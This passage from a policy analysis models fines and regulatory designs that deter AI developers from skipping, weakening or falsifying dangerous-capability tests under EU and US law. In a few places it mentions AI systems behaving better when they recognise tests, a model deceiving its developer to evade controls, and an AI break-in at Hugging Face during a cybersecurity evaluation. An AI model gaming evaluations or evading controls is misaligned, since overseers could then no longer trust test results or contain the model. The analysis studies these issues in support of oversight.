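| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | An auditor the developer hires; the Attorney General can sue | As in California, or having no audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 (framework and audit from 1 January 2028) |

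### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, developers should evaluate these models especially before first putting them on the market, and should document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

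A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't itself binding. The Code of Practice is more definite about timing. Its signatories must assess a new model before release and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, before a significant update. But signing is voluntary, so a developer that hasn't signed has more room to argue about when it must finish its tests.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's main rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to its model, or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is the same for all of these. Amendments to the Act in 2026 did not change the amounts.

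If the developer in the running example has a worldwide turnover of $30 billion, its maximum fine is $900 million. Multiplying that by 0.45, the gap between q1 and q0, gives an expected deterrent of $405 million, about four times what the developer gains by breaking the rule. A quarter of the maximum fine would be just enough to deter it. The full fine would be more than enough even if the developer paid it ten years later, when it would be worth about $347 million in today's money.

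Fines based on turnover are weakest against a company with a lot of investors' money but few customers. If turnover is below about $7.4 billion, a 3% fine is less than $222 million. If turnover is below €500 million, the €15 million alternative applies, and the expected deterrent is less than €7 million.

The law bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which also helps fast-growing companies. If the developer's turnover had tripled from $10 billion to $30 billion, the maximum could be $300 million instead of $900 million. Article 101 doesn't specify whether the preceding year is the one before the breach or the one before the Commission's decision. Investigations can take years, so the choice of year could greatly change the maximum.

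The maximum fine can also be too high for a developer that earns little in Europe, because it is based on worldwide sales. With a false-sanction rate of 5%, a compliant developer facing a $900 million fine expects to lose $45 million to mistaken fines. If its European profit were smaller than that, it would do better to leave the European market. The Commission can avoid this by setting a lower fine. It has to consider proportionality, the breach's seriousness and duration, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice.

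Several safeguards should keep mistaken fines rare. The European Commission must show intent or negligence, so a careful developer that makes an honest mistake shouldn't have to pay. Under the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and the risk of an increase may put some developers off appealing.

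The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting when the breach ends if it was a continuing one. Each step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. This suits breaches that may stay hidden for a long time, such as a doctored report.

Whether the Commission will use these powers is less certain. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about their practices. If dialogue isn't sufficient, it may use its formal powers, which include having a model withdrawn or recalled. A Commission official described a similar approach in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The article also quotes the Digital SME Alliance,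 a small-business association, which complained that Europe had stayed silent about a recent AI break-in.

Dialogue is a reasonable response to an unclear rule, but it weakens deterrence if developers expect it to replace fines. Suppose the AI Office settles three in four cases through dialogue instead of fines, whether or not the developer broke the rule. The expected deterrent from a $900 million fine then falls from $405 million to about $101 million, which is barely enough to prevent a violation. If the office settles four in five cases this way, the deterrent falls to $81 million, which is too little, and the developer breaks the rule.

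The Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run evaluations for it. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with developers. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but it may make the evaluators who know developers' systems best among the hardest to appoint.

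### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate nationwide.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the first of them. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, because a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or escaped control.

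The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does if the model has them, and how it uses outside assessors. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, and their results. The law doesn't prescribe a test or name a result that would stop a release.

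A developer therefore has a legal duty to run a particular evaluation only if its own framework promises it. Suppose one developer promises two weeks of biological testing on a version of the model without trained-in refusals, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both test for three days, only the first has clearly broken the law. Fining broken promises without setting a minimum gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Developers may still avoid very weak frameworks because customers and journalists can read them.

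The laws address false reports more directly. They bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. They also bar large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which protects a developer that tested honestly but missed something.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report at release, though a shorter one, and they must report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements. But the sections that set the $1 million and $3 million fines cover only large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue could make a false statement about its model without risking those fines.

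California has no inspector who routinely checks developers' tests. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Only the Attorney General can sue for a fine, and will have to rely heavily on public documents and whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who manage serious risks and report a violation. Those employees can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

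New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires slightly more than California's law because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can require more reporting and charges large developers for its running costs. This funding could protect the office from budget cuts once all the developers seem to be complying.

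Illinois comes closest to requiring inspection. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make frontier developers hire independent auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be technically competent and get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings.

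The audit has weaknesses. The developer chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on site, which protects secrets but makes it harder to compare thousands of test records. The developer then sends the state a redacted report. The audit covers compliance with the developer's framework and the law's publication rules, so an auditor could find full compliance with a framework that promises very little testing.

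### What counts as one violation?

None of the three state laws defines what counts as a single violation when fines are calculated. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* gives examples of violations, such as failing to publish a framework, omitting a required disclosure or not reporting an incident. An Attorney General could argue that each missing document, or each model released in breach of the framework, is a separate violation.

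At $1 million per violation, fines would reach the $222 million minimum in the running example only after 223 violations. In New York and Illinois, it would take 75, because each violation after the first can cost $3 million. A developer that skips one evaluation might break several promises in its framework and publish two or three misleading statements, but it would be hard to count those as 75 separate violations.

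Counting each day as a separate violation would increase the total fine faster, but courts may not allow it. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and fine them $1,000 for each day it is missing. Because the main penalty doesn't mention days, a court could infer that legislators didn't intend it to apply daily. The laws also leave open whether a second breach in the same case counts as a later violation, or only one that follows an earlier judgment.

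The EU doesn't have this problem, because its maximum fine depends on turnover, not the number of violations. Article 101 doesn't settle whether several breaches could each bring a maximum fine, but for a large developer one such fine is enough. The EU texts also mention periodic penalty payments, which would increase the longer a developer failed to comply, but they don't set a rate for these payments.

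### The maximums in the running example

The table multiplies each maximum penalty by 0.45. The developer gains $100 million by breaking the rule, so an expected penalty below that amount is too small to deter it.

| Penalty | Maximum fine | Expected deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover of $30 billion | $900 million | $405 million |
| EU, turnover of $5 billion | $150 million | $67.5 million |
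| One violation in California | $1 million | $0.45 million |
| One later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $1.35 million |
| A first violation in all three states at once | $3 million | $1.35 million |
| California's maximum before legislators cut it | $10 million | $4.5 million |
| New York's maximum for a later violation before the amendment | $30 million | $13.5 million |

The last two rows show that the states considered larger fines. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records that legislators reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's amendment cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original amounts would have been far too small for this developer.

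An earlier Californian design came closer to deterring the developer in the running example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. If that computing had cost $1 billion, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. A $300 million penalty would have deterred the developer, but it was available only after a first violation.

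Even if Illinois's auditors caught every violator and never accused anyone by mistake, a single fine, capped at $1 million, would deter only breaches worth less than that to the company. That may be enough to get companies to publish documents they have already written or to report an incident on time, but it is far less than the value of releasing a frontier model a few weeks early.

A developer can also lose customers. If the developer in the running example lost a case brought by a state and then lost business worth $221 million in profit, the fine and the lost profit together would be enough to deter it. Illinois's audits may deter developers mainly through lost business, because developers must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. Large business customers might well leave a supplier whose auditor found that it had skipped its safety tests, but they're less likely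 to care about a dispute over whether elicitation was thorough enough.

### The federal government

No general federal law requires dangerous-capability evaluations, but the federal government has blocked models anyway. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a licensing requirement, and a developer that declines to take part hasn't broken a rule.

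On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which describes these events, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

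A withdrawal like this can cost far more than a state fine. If the developer in the running example earned its $1 billion profit evenly over a year, 19 days off the market would cost it about $52 million, more than fifty times California's maximum fine for one violation. The government could also extend the withdrawal if the developer refused to cooperate.

But the threat may do little to encourage testing. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose details of the voluntary arrangement. If developers can't tell what conduct would lead to another withdrawal, they may conclude that thorough testing won't protect them. In the extreme case, q1 equals q0 and the threat gives them no reason to test, though it still makes releasing a model in the United States less attractive.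 Developers might still test more if they thought the results would help persuade officials to allow a release.

Export controls do have one advantage over the state laws. The government can act faster, while a dangerous model is still new, because it doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. But a developer may lose weeks of sales before anyone reviews the decision, which makes mistakes more expensive.

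### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering more formal ways to vet models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
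|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring pre-deployment evaluation. If a developer needs approval to release its model, it has to satisfy the regulator before it earns anything. A regulator that finds the testing inadequate can withhold approval, and with it the $1 billion profit in the running example, without having to collect a fine. Skipping the test would be almost impossible to hide, but weak tests and false reports could still go undetected.

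Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a dangerous release, but without binding standards it would be harder to penalise a developer for testing badly. If a developer skipped most of its tests and the model turned out to be harmless, the regulator would have little reason to block the model, and the developer would keep what it saved by skipping them.

The SAFE AI Act combines on-site inspection with liability for harm. The liability provision would help victims when a model does something nobody intended, such as breaking into another company's systems. It seems less suited to cases where a criminal uses a model to build a weapon, since the model then does what its user wants. Developers' limited assets would still weaken liability for a catastrophe.

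The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most would take effect around July 2028, and several generations of models could come out before then.

### Suits over harm

While legislators debate new rules, state attorneys general have been suing under existing law after people report harm. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has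 built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits.

These cases are examples of harm-triggered enforcement, although part of the complaint is that OpenAI misled the public. The three state laws on frontier AI preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so they don't block these cases, and their $1 million and $3 million maximums don't limit what a court can award for an injury.

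Under American law, the developer in the running example faces an expected deterrent of $20 million from liability for harm, compared with $0.45 million from one Californian fine. Together, the two provide only about a fifth of the $100 million needed.

The state laws may help victims indirectly by creating evidence. If a developer published a framework and then ignored it, victims could use the framework to argue that the developer was negligent. Developers must also keep unredacted copies of documents they publish with redactions, but only for five years. Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that, which would be more useful if harm took a long time to emerge.

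Lawsuits over ordinary injuries give developers little reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations, because those evaluations do little to prevent such injuries. If OpenAI lost all of these cases, it could sensibly respond by improving its age checks and its handling of mental-health conversations, without changing its biological tests.

A case that California filed on 16 November is closer to the subject. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes the state's claim that inadequate safeguards made July's attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". Weil's argument for penalising near misses requires a solvent developer and a court that can hear the case, which remain after an incident of this kind but not after a catastrophe.

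SB 53 might not require a developer to report that its model broke into another company's systems, if the break-in injured nobody and did a few million dollars of damage. The developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The attack on Hugging Face also happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Making developers pay for damage caused by their tests gives them a reason to isolate the models they are testing, but it makes testing more expensive and so raises the fine needed to stop developers from skipping it.

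## How should penalties differ for skipped tests, weak tests and false reports?

The EU's maximum fine is the same whether a developer skipped its test or lied about the result. But the fine needed to deter a breach depends on how much the developer gains from it, how often inspectors catch it and how often they accuse innocent developers. In the running example, a developer gains $100 million by skipping the test, but could gain the model's entire $1 billion profit by hiding a result that would have kept the model off the market.

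### Skipped tests

If the law requires test logs, inspectors need very little judgement to establish that a developer skipped a test. Suppose they catch 95% of developers that skip the test and wrongly accuse one in a thousand of the rest. The smallest fine that deters skipping is then $105 million, barely more than the gain from skipping.

A fixed fine suits a skipped test because there is little to dispute. Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a developer that releases a model without a required audit could be liable regardless of what anyone there knew or intended.

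The regulator can also bar the model from the market until the developer runs the test. If it does this before release, the developer gains nothing by skipping, because it still has to pay for the test and gets no head start. If the regulator finds out a month after release, the developer has already had a month of early sales, which a daily fine can offset. If the $100 million came from releasing 50 days early, the developer would gain $2 million a day, and a fine of $2.2 million for each day on sale would be enough.

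deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes rules that would make later breaches just as clear. A certificate would cover one fixed version of an AI system and expire on a set date, so running an altered or expired system would plainly break the rule.

The main drawback of strict penalties for skipping tests is that a developer can avoid the fine by running a superficial test. Weak testing therefore needs some penalty too.

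### Weak tests

Inspectors make most of their mistakes when judging whether a test was too weak. Suppose a weak test saves the developer $40 million, and inspectors catch 30% of weak tests but wrongly condemn 5% of good ones. The smallest fine that deters weak testing is then $160 million, and a compliant developer expects to lose $8 million to mistaken fines. If the regulator instead set the fine at $3 billion, which might be about right for a serious lie, a compliant developer would expect to lose $150 million.

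Ordering the developer to redo the test is a gentler response, but it doesn't deter on its own. A developer with a 30% chance of being made to spend the $40 million still expects to save $28 million. The regulator therefore also needs to impose a moderate fine, preferably after a hearing. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct an auditor's factual errors, which should reduce mistaken fines.

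### Licences that grow with the evidence

Regulators could also make developers bet on their own compliance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which an AI provider pays an entry fee, C, and picks a licence from a menu. The licence sets the highest price the provider may charge, based on how its model performs on a sample of test data. The regulator caps that price at R.

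The menu has to meet two conditions. *Obedience* means that no licence gives a non-compliant provider an expected value above the fee, C. *Feasibility* means that every compliant provider can find at least one licence with an expected value above C. If both hold, non-compliant providers stay out and compliant ones enter, even though the regulator never sees their training data or model weights.

In one version, the licence starts out worth the fee, and each test result multiplies its value by

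1 + λ(h − τ).

Here h is the score on that test, τ is the legal threshold, and λ is a stake the provider chooses. A provider confident of passing can choose a larger stake.

A regulator could adapt this to weak tests by having an inspector with better tools rerun ten of the developer's tests. Suppose the law requires more than 80% of the developer's reported results to hold up. Each result scores 1 if it holds up and 0 if it doesn't. If the stake is 1, each result that holds up multiplies the licence's value by 1.2, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.2. The table assumes a fee of $15 million.

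| Chance that each result holds up | Average multiplier per result | Expected value after ten results |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.90 | $5 million |
| 80% | 1.00 | $15 million |
| 95% | 1.15 | $61 million |

Only the developer in the last row can expect to make money by entering. More reruns would widen the gap between that developer and the others.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a *credal set*, a closed and convex set. Roughly, any random mixture of models that break the rule must also break the rule. A mixture's expected value from a licence is the average of its parts' expected values from that licence, so if none of the parts can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. A rule that treats the mixture as compliant therefore forces the regulator to turn away a compliant provider or let in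 a non-compliant one.

Rules that combine several tests often fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 60% of dangerous biology requests and more than 60% of dangerous cyber requests. One model refuses 90% of the biology requests but 40% of the cyber ones, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule. If a developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined system would refuse 65% of each kind and pass, though neither model has improved.

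The regulator could reject all such mixtures, but it would also turn away some compliant developers. It could instead set a threshold for a weighted average of the scores. Averaging seems a poor choice for catastrophic risks, because good safeguards against cyberattacks don't make up for bad ones against pathogens.

Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that prohibited three distributions of evidence and a provider that mixed them equally. When the regulator tested against each distribution separately, the provider got a profitable licence. When the regulator also tested against mixtures of the three, the provider could no longer profit from a licence, so it stayed out.

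Another experiment used models that classify photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model tended to rely on the background. The fee was 15. After an initial 300 samples, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's provider never recovered the fee. In a fairness experiment, the regulator had only a biased estimate of how unequally a model treated two groups, and some compliant providers close to the legal limit could stay out.

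These experiments differ greatly from testing whether a model can help build a weapon. The theory also treats each provider's model as fixed and omits what a developer saves by breaking the rule. In the running example, suppose a developer keeps all its earnings from the model if it passes inspection and none if it fails. A violator would earn $1.1 billion if it passed, which happens half the time, so the fee must be at least $550 million to keep it out. A compliant developer passes 95% of the time and would have an expected $400 million left after paying the fee.

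A refundable deposit would cost compliant developers much less than a non-refundable fee. With a deposit of $1.1 billion, returned if the developer passes, a violator would expect to break even and a compliant developer would expect to make $895 million. The regulator also holds the money from the start, so it doesn't have to collect a fine years later. But a small developer may be unable to raise the deposit. If inspection were accurate enough that only 6% of violators passed, a non-refundable fee of $66 million would be enough.

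None of these designs works if the AI system behaves better whenever it recognises a test. In deVadoss's calculation, a system fails 6% of its tasks in real use, above the legal limit of 5%, but cuts its failures by 60% on tasks it recognises as tests. It gets certified 74% of the time if it recognises every test, but 0.2% of the time if the auditor secretly chooses in advance which real tasks to check. Secret checks would work well for testing a model's safeguards in everyday use, but less well for finding rare dangerous capabilities, because few real users try to make a pathogen.

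### False reports

A developer that hides an adverse result has the most to gain, and inspectors may never see the evidence. The evidence is more likely to emerge later, through an employee, another evaluator or an accident. Regulators should therefore be able to impose the penalty years later, and it should be large enough to offset a low detection rate.

But if the developer can destroy all trace of a bad result, no fine is large enough to deter it from doing so. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise proves that, in insurance, no finite penalty makes honest reporting the best choice when nobody can detect a profitable false report. The insurer must improve its checks, remove the option to make that report, or accept some lying. For capability tests, removing the option could mean sending every result automatically to a log that the developer can't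 edit.

When later evidence arrives, the penalty can depend on how far the report was from the truth. deVadoss applies this idea to companies that declare how customers will use an AI system. The auditor tests the system on the declared mix of tasks, so the company has a reason to exaggerate the share of easy ones.

The regulator later observes the tasks that customers actually gave the system and scores the declaration against each one. The score for a task is

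the sum over all kinds of task of (declared share − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 for the kind of task that occurred and 0 for every other kind. The company pays a penalty of λ times its average score over all the observed tasks. Suppose half the tasks are routine coding and half are security work, but the company declares 90% routine coding. Each routine task then scores 0.02 and each security task 1.62, for an average of 0.82. An honest declaration would average 0.50, and any other declaration would average more. Statisticians call a formula with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

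deVadoss simulated 500 invented worlds, each with eight kinds of use and failure rates between 1% and 12%. In 421 of them, the system's true failure rate was above the 5% limit. The table shows how often those systems got certified anyway. A penalty weight of 1 means that λ equals the value of being certified.

| Penalty weight | Worlds in which honesty paid best | Unsupported certifications |
|---|---|---|
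| 0 | 2% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2% |

With a penalty weight of 10, unsupported certifications were about as rare as if every company had been honest. But making honesty the best choice in every world would have required a weight of 939. The median weight needed was 1.33 and the 90th percentile was 13.8. Some very small lies still benefit a company because a small lie improves the chance of certification roughly in proportion to its size, while the expected penalty grows with the square of its size. A regulator should therefore choose a penalty that prevents harmful lies rather than try to eliminate every exaggeration.

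This formula also charges honest companies. With a weight of 10, the honest company in the coding example would pay five times what certification is worth to it, so no company would apply. The regulator can fix this by subtracting the part of the average score that depends only on how customers used the system, which is 0.50 in the example. The incentive to be honest stays the same, and an honest company with many customers pays almost nothing.

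Unlike declarations of use, capability reports can't be checked against everyday traffic, which doesn't reveal whether a model could help make a weapon. Independent retests could provide that evidence instead. The developer would report how often a skilled evaluator should expect the model to succeed at each dangerous task, and independent evaluators would then attempt those tasks with the model.

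Suppose a developer knows that its model succeeds 60% of the time but reports 10%. The squared error is 0.25, so if evaluators always retest, a charge of $4 billion times the squared error would offset a $1 billion gain from the false report. A developer that honestly reported 50% would pay only $40 million, because its squared error is 0.01. With about ten frontier releases a year, retesting all of them seems feasible.

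The charge is the same whether the developer lied or ran such a weak test that it believed the 10% figure. That gives developers a good reason to test thoroughly, but $1 billion is a harsh penalty for incompetence. A sensible compromise would be a smaller charge for inaccurate reports, with a separate, much larger fine when records or witnesses show that the developer lied.

### Deploying despite an adverse result

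When the regulator already has the adverse result, it can prohibit the release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the violation is public, and the regulator can order the model off the market within days. If that takes two weeks, the developer in the running example makes about $40 million, and a fine slightly above that is enough to deter it. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can undo the release, so the fine would have to be based on everything the developer stands to gain, which could be $1 billion or more.

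A mistaken bar costs this developer about $2.7 million a day, so the developer needs a fast appeal. It also needs a way to fix the model and try again, but a developer could then keep retaking the test until it passed by luck.

deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 attempts at certification, in which 30% of the attempts involved a system exactly at the failure limit, which should not pass. When every attempt faced the same standard, 23% of the sequences included at least one false certification. When the regulator halved the permitted chance of error after each attempt, only 1% did, but the regulator also certified just 21% of the acceptable systems. For catastrophic risks, it seems reasonable to make each retest harder, as long as a developer that has substantially changed its model can apply for a fresh start.

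### Discounts for confessing

Developers often know about a breach long before an inspector does. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) shows how a regulator can get violators to confess without weakening deterrence. A violator that confesses is certain to pay a fine, but the fine is equal to or slightly below the expected fine for staying silent.

In the running example, a developer that confesses pays $111 million, which is the $222 million fine multiplied by the 50% detection rate. A compliant developer expects to lose $11 million to mistaken fines, so breaking the rule and confessing still costs $100 million more than complying, which cancels out the gain from the violation. The regulator doesn't have to inspect developers that confess, so it can spend the money it saves on inspecting others. Kaplow and Shavell find that inspectors' mistakes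 make confessions more valuable, because the regulator would otherwise have to inspect more often to maintain deterrence.

A larger discount would bring in more confessions but could make the breach profitable. If confessing carried no penalty, the developer could release its model early, make $100 million and then confess.

America's environmental regulator, the EPA, splits fines into two parts, one reflecting the violation's seriousness and the other recovering whatever the company gained from it. The agency waives the whole first part if the company finds the violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and meets seven other conditions. It can still collect the second part. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify for the waiver.

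Faults that a company finds through legally required monitoring don't qualify either. A law on AI testing should probably not exclude them, because a developer might first learn from a mandatory audit that its test was weak.

The evidence on whether companies will report their own serious violations is discouraging. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA policy with those found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to involve reporting than emissions. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that had not, and found no sign that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the policy.

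Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* is more positive. It found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records.

AI developers would probably also confess mainly to minor breaches. A developer that admits to doctoring a report may lose the AI model's remaining sales as well as paying the fine, so the discount on the fine would have to be very large to persuade it to confess. Employees may be a better source of confessions. Angelucci and Han find that an authority should reduce the penalty for an employer that reports its employees' misconduct but punish those employees in full. In their model, employees can also confess, and this policy makes them more afraid of staying silent about what they did.

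Under a policy it announced in March 2026, the US Department of Justice will decline to prosecute a company that discloses its crimes, cooperates and remedies the wrongdoing, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Companies that narrowly miss these conditions can still have their penalties reduced by 50% to 75%, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. The policy doesn't cover individuals.

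### Menus and liability shields

A regulator could also let developers choose from a menu of regulatory terms. Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, points out that regulators often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that companies take advantage of this. If the menu is well designed, developers' choices could reveal some of this information.

Suppose developers can either run the evaluation and open their records to an auditor, which costs about $100 million, or keep their records private and be strictly liable for harm. Suppose also that they could pay for all the harm traced to them. The untested developer in the running example has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion harm, which would be traced to it half the time. Liability would cost it an expected $250 million, so it would choose the evaluation. The safer developer from the earlier comparison,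 whose untested model has a 0.01% chance of causing the same harm, with the same chance of tracing, would expect to pay only $2.5 million and would choose liability. Both choices would be best for society.

But the riskier developer can pay only $5 billion, which reduces its expected liability to $25 million. It would therefore choose liability too, and the menu would let the most dangerous developers avoid testing. To prevent this, the regulator would have to require about $20 billion of insurance from anyone who chose liability. Developers that don't know how dangerous their models are could also choose the wrong option.

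A liability shield, which protects certified developers from tort claims over customers' misuse, also rewards them for choosing oversight. For the developer in the running example, the shield is worth less than the evaluation costs. It could still encourage candour if developers lost it for lying but not for honest mistakes.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that several licensed private bodies compete to certify developers. These bodies might go easy on developers to win business, and the proposal includes safeguards against this. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

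### Criminal penalties

A criminal conviction publicly condemns what a company did, and a court can also put the company on probation and supervise its reforms. Slabe proposes a corporate offence modelled on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. A company would be guilty if an AI system it had developed and deployed, even internally, caused harm above a set threshold, unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The burden of proof would fall on the company because it holds the evidence.

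This offence requires harm, so it wouldn't cover a false report that inspectors uncover before it causes harm. Legislators would need a separate offence of knowingly giving the regulator false results or concealing adverse ones. The threat of prison would be most useful here, because it doesn't depend on what the company can pay. Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening to imprison violators who don't confess lets the authorities inspect less often. If inspectors never make mistakes, every violator in their model confesses and nobody goes to prison.

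Inspectors make mistakes, and a wrongful prison sentence is much worse than a wrongful fine. Slabe objects to strict criminal liability because convicting companies that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and discourage useful work. The same reasoning suggests not using criminal penalties in disputes about whether a test was thorough enough.

Even a narrow offence could lead executives to avoid learning about bad results. Requiring a named executive to receive and sign the full results would make it harder to claim ignorance.

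### A schedule for one developer

The table gives a separate fine for each breach by the developer in the running example. The gains and inspection rates are invented, but the rates reflect how hard each breach is to prove. The false-report row assumes that an honest report would have kept the model off the market, and that the regulator requires strong evidence of a lie.

| Breach | Gain | q1 | q0 | Fine | Added expected fine, (q1 − q0)F | Expected loss when compliant |
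|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | $100 million | 0.95 | 0.001 | $120 million | $114 million | $0.1 million |
| Weak test | $40 million | 0.30 | 0.05 | $170 million | $42.5 million | $8.5 million |
| False report | $1 billion | 0.35 | 0.005 | $3 billion | $1.035 billion | $15 million |
| Deployment despite an adverse result | $40 million | 0.99 | 0.001 | $100 million | $99 million | $0.1 million |

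The schedule meets the deterrence condition because the added expected fine is larger than the gain in every row. It also meets the participation condition, because a compliant developer expects to lose about $24 million to mistaken fines out of a lawful profit of $1 billion. The four fines total $3.39 billion, which the developer can pay, so a developer that has already run a weak test still has much more to lose by lying about it.

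A flat $3 billion fine for every breach would also deter them all, but a compliant developer would then expect to lose $171 million, mostly to mistaken findings of weak testing. A developer with a lawful profit of $80 million would leave the market under the flat fine but stay in it under the schedule.

The regulator would also bar deployment until the developer had run any missing tests, and would order it to redo weak ones. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a developer that confessed to a weak test would pay $51 million, which is 30% of the fine.

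The false-report fine is the penalty most likely to fail, because if inspectors caught fewer than about one in five false reports, the fine would have to exceed the $5 billion the developer can pay. The regulator would then need better access to records, more tips from employees or a credible threat of prosecution.

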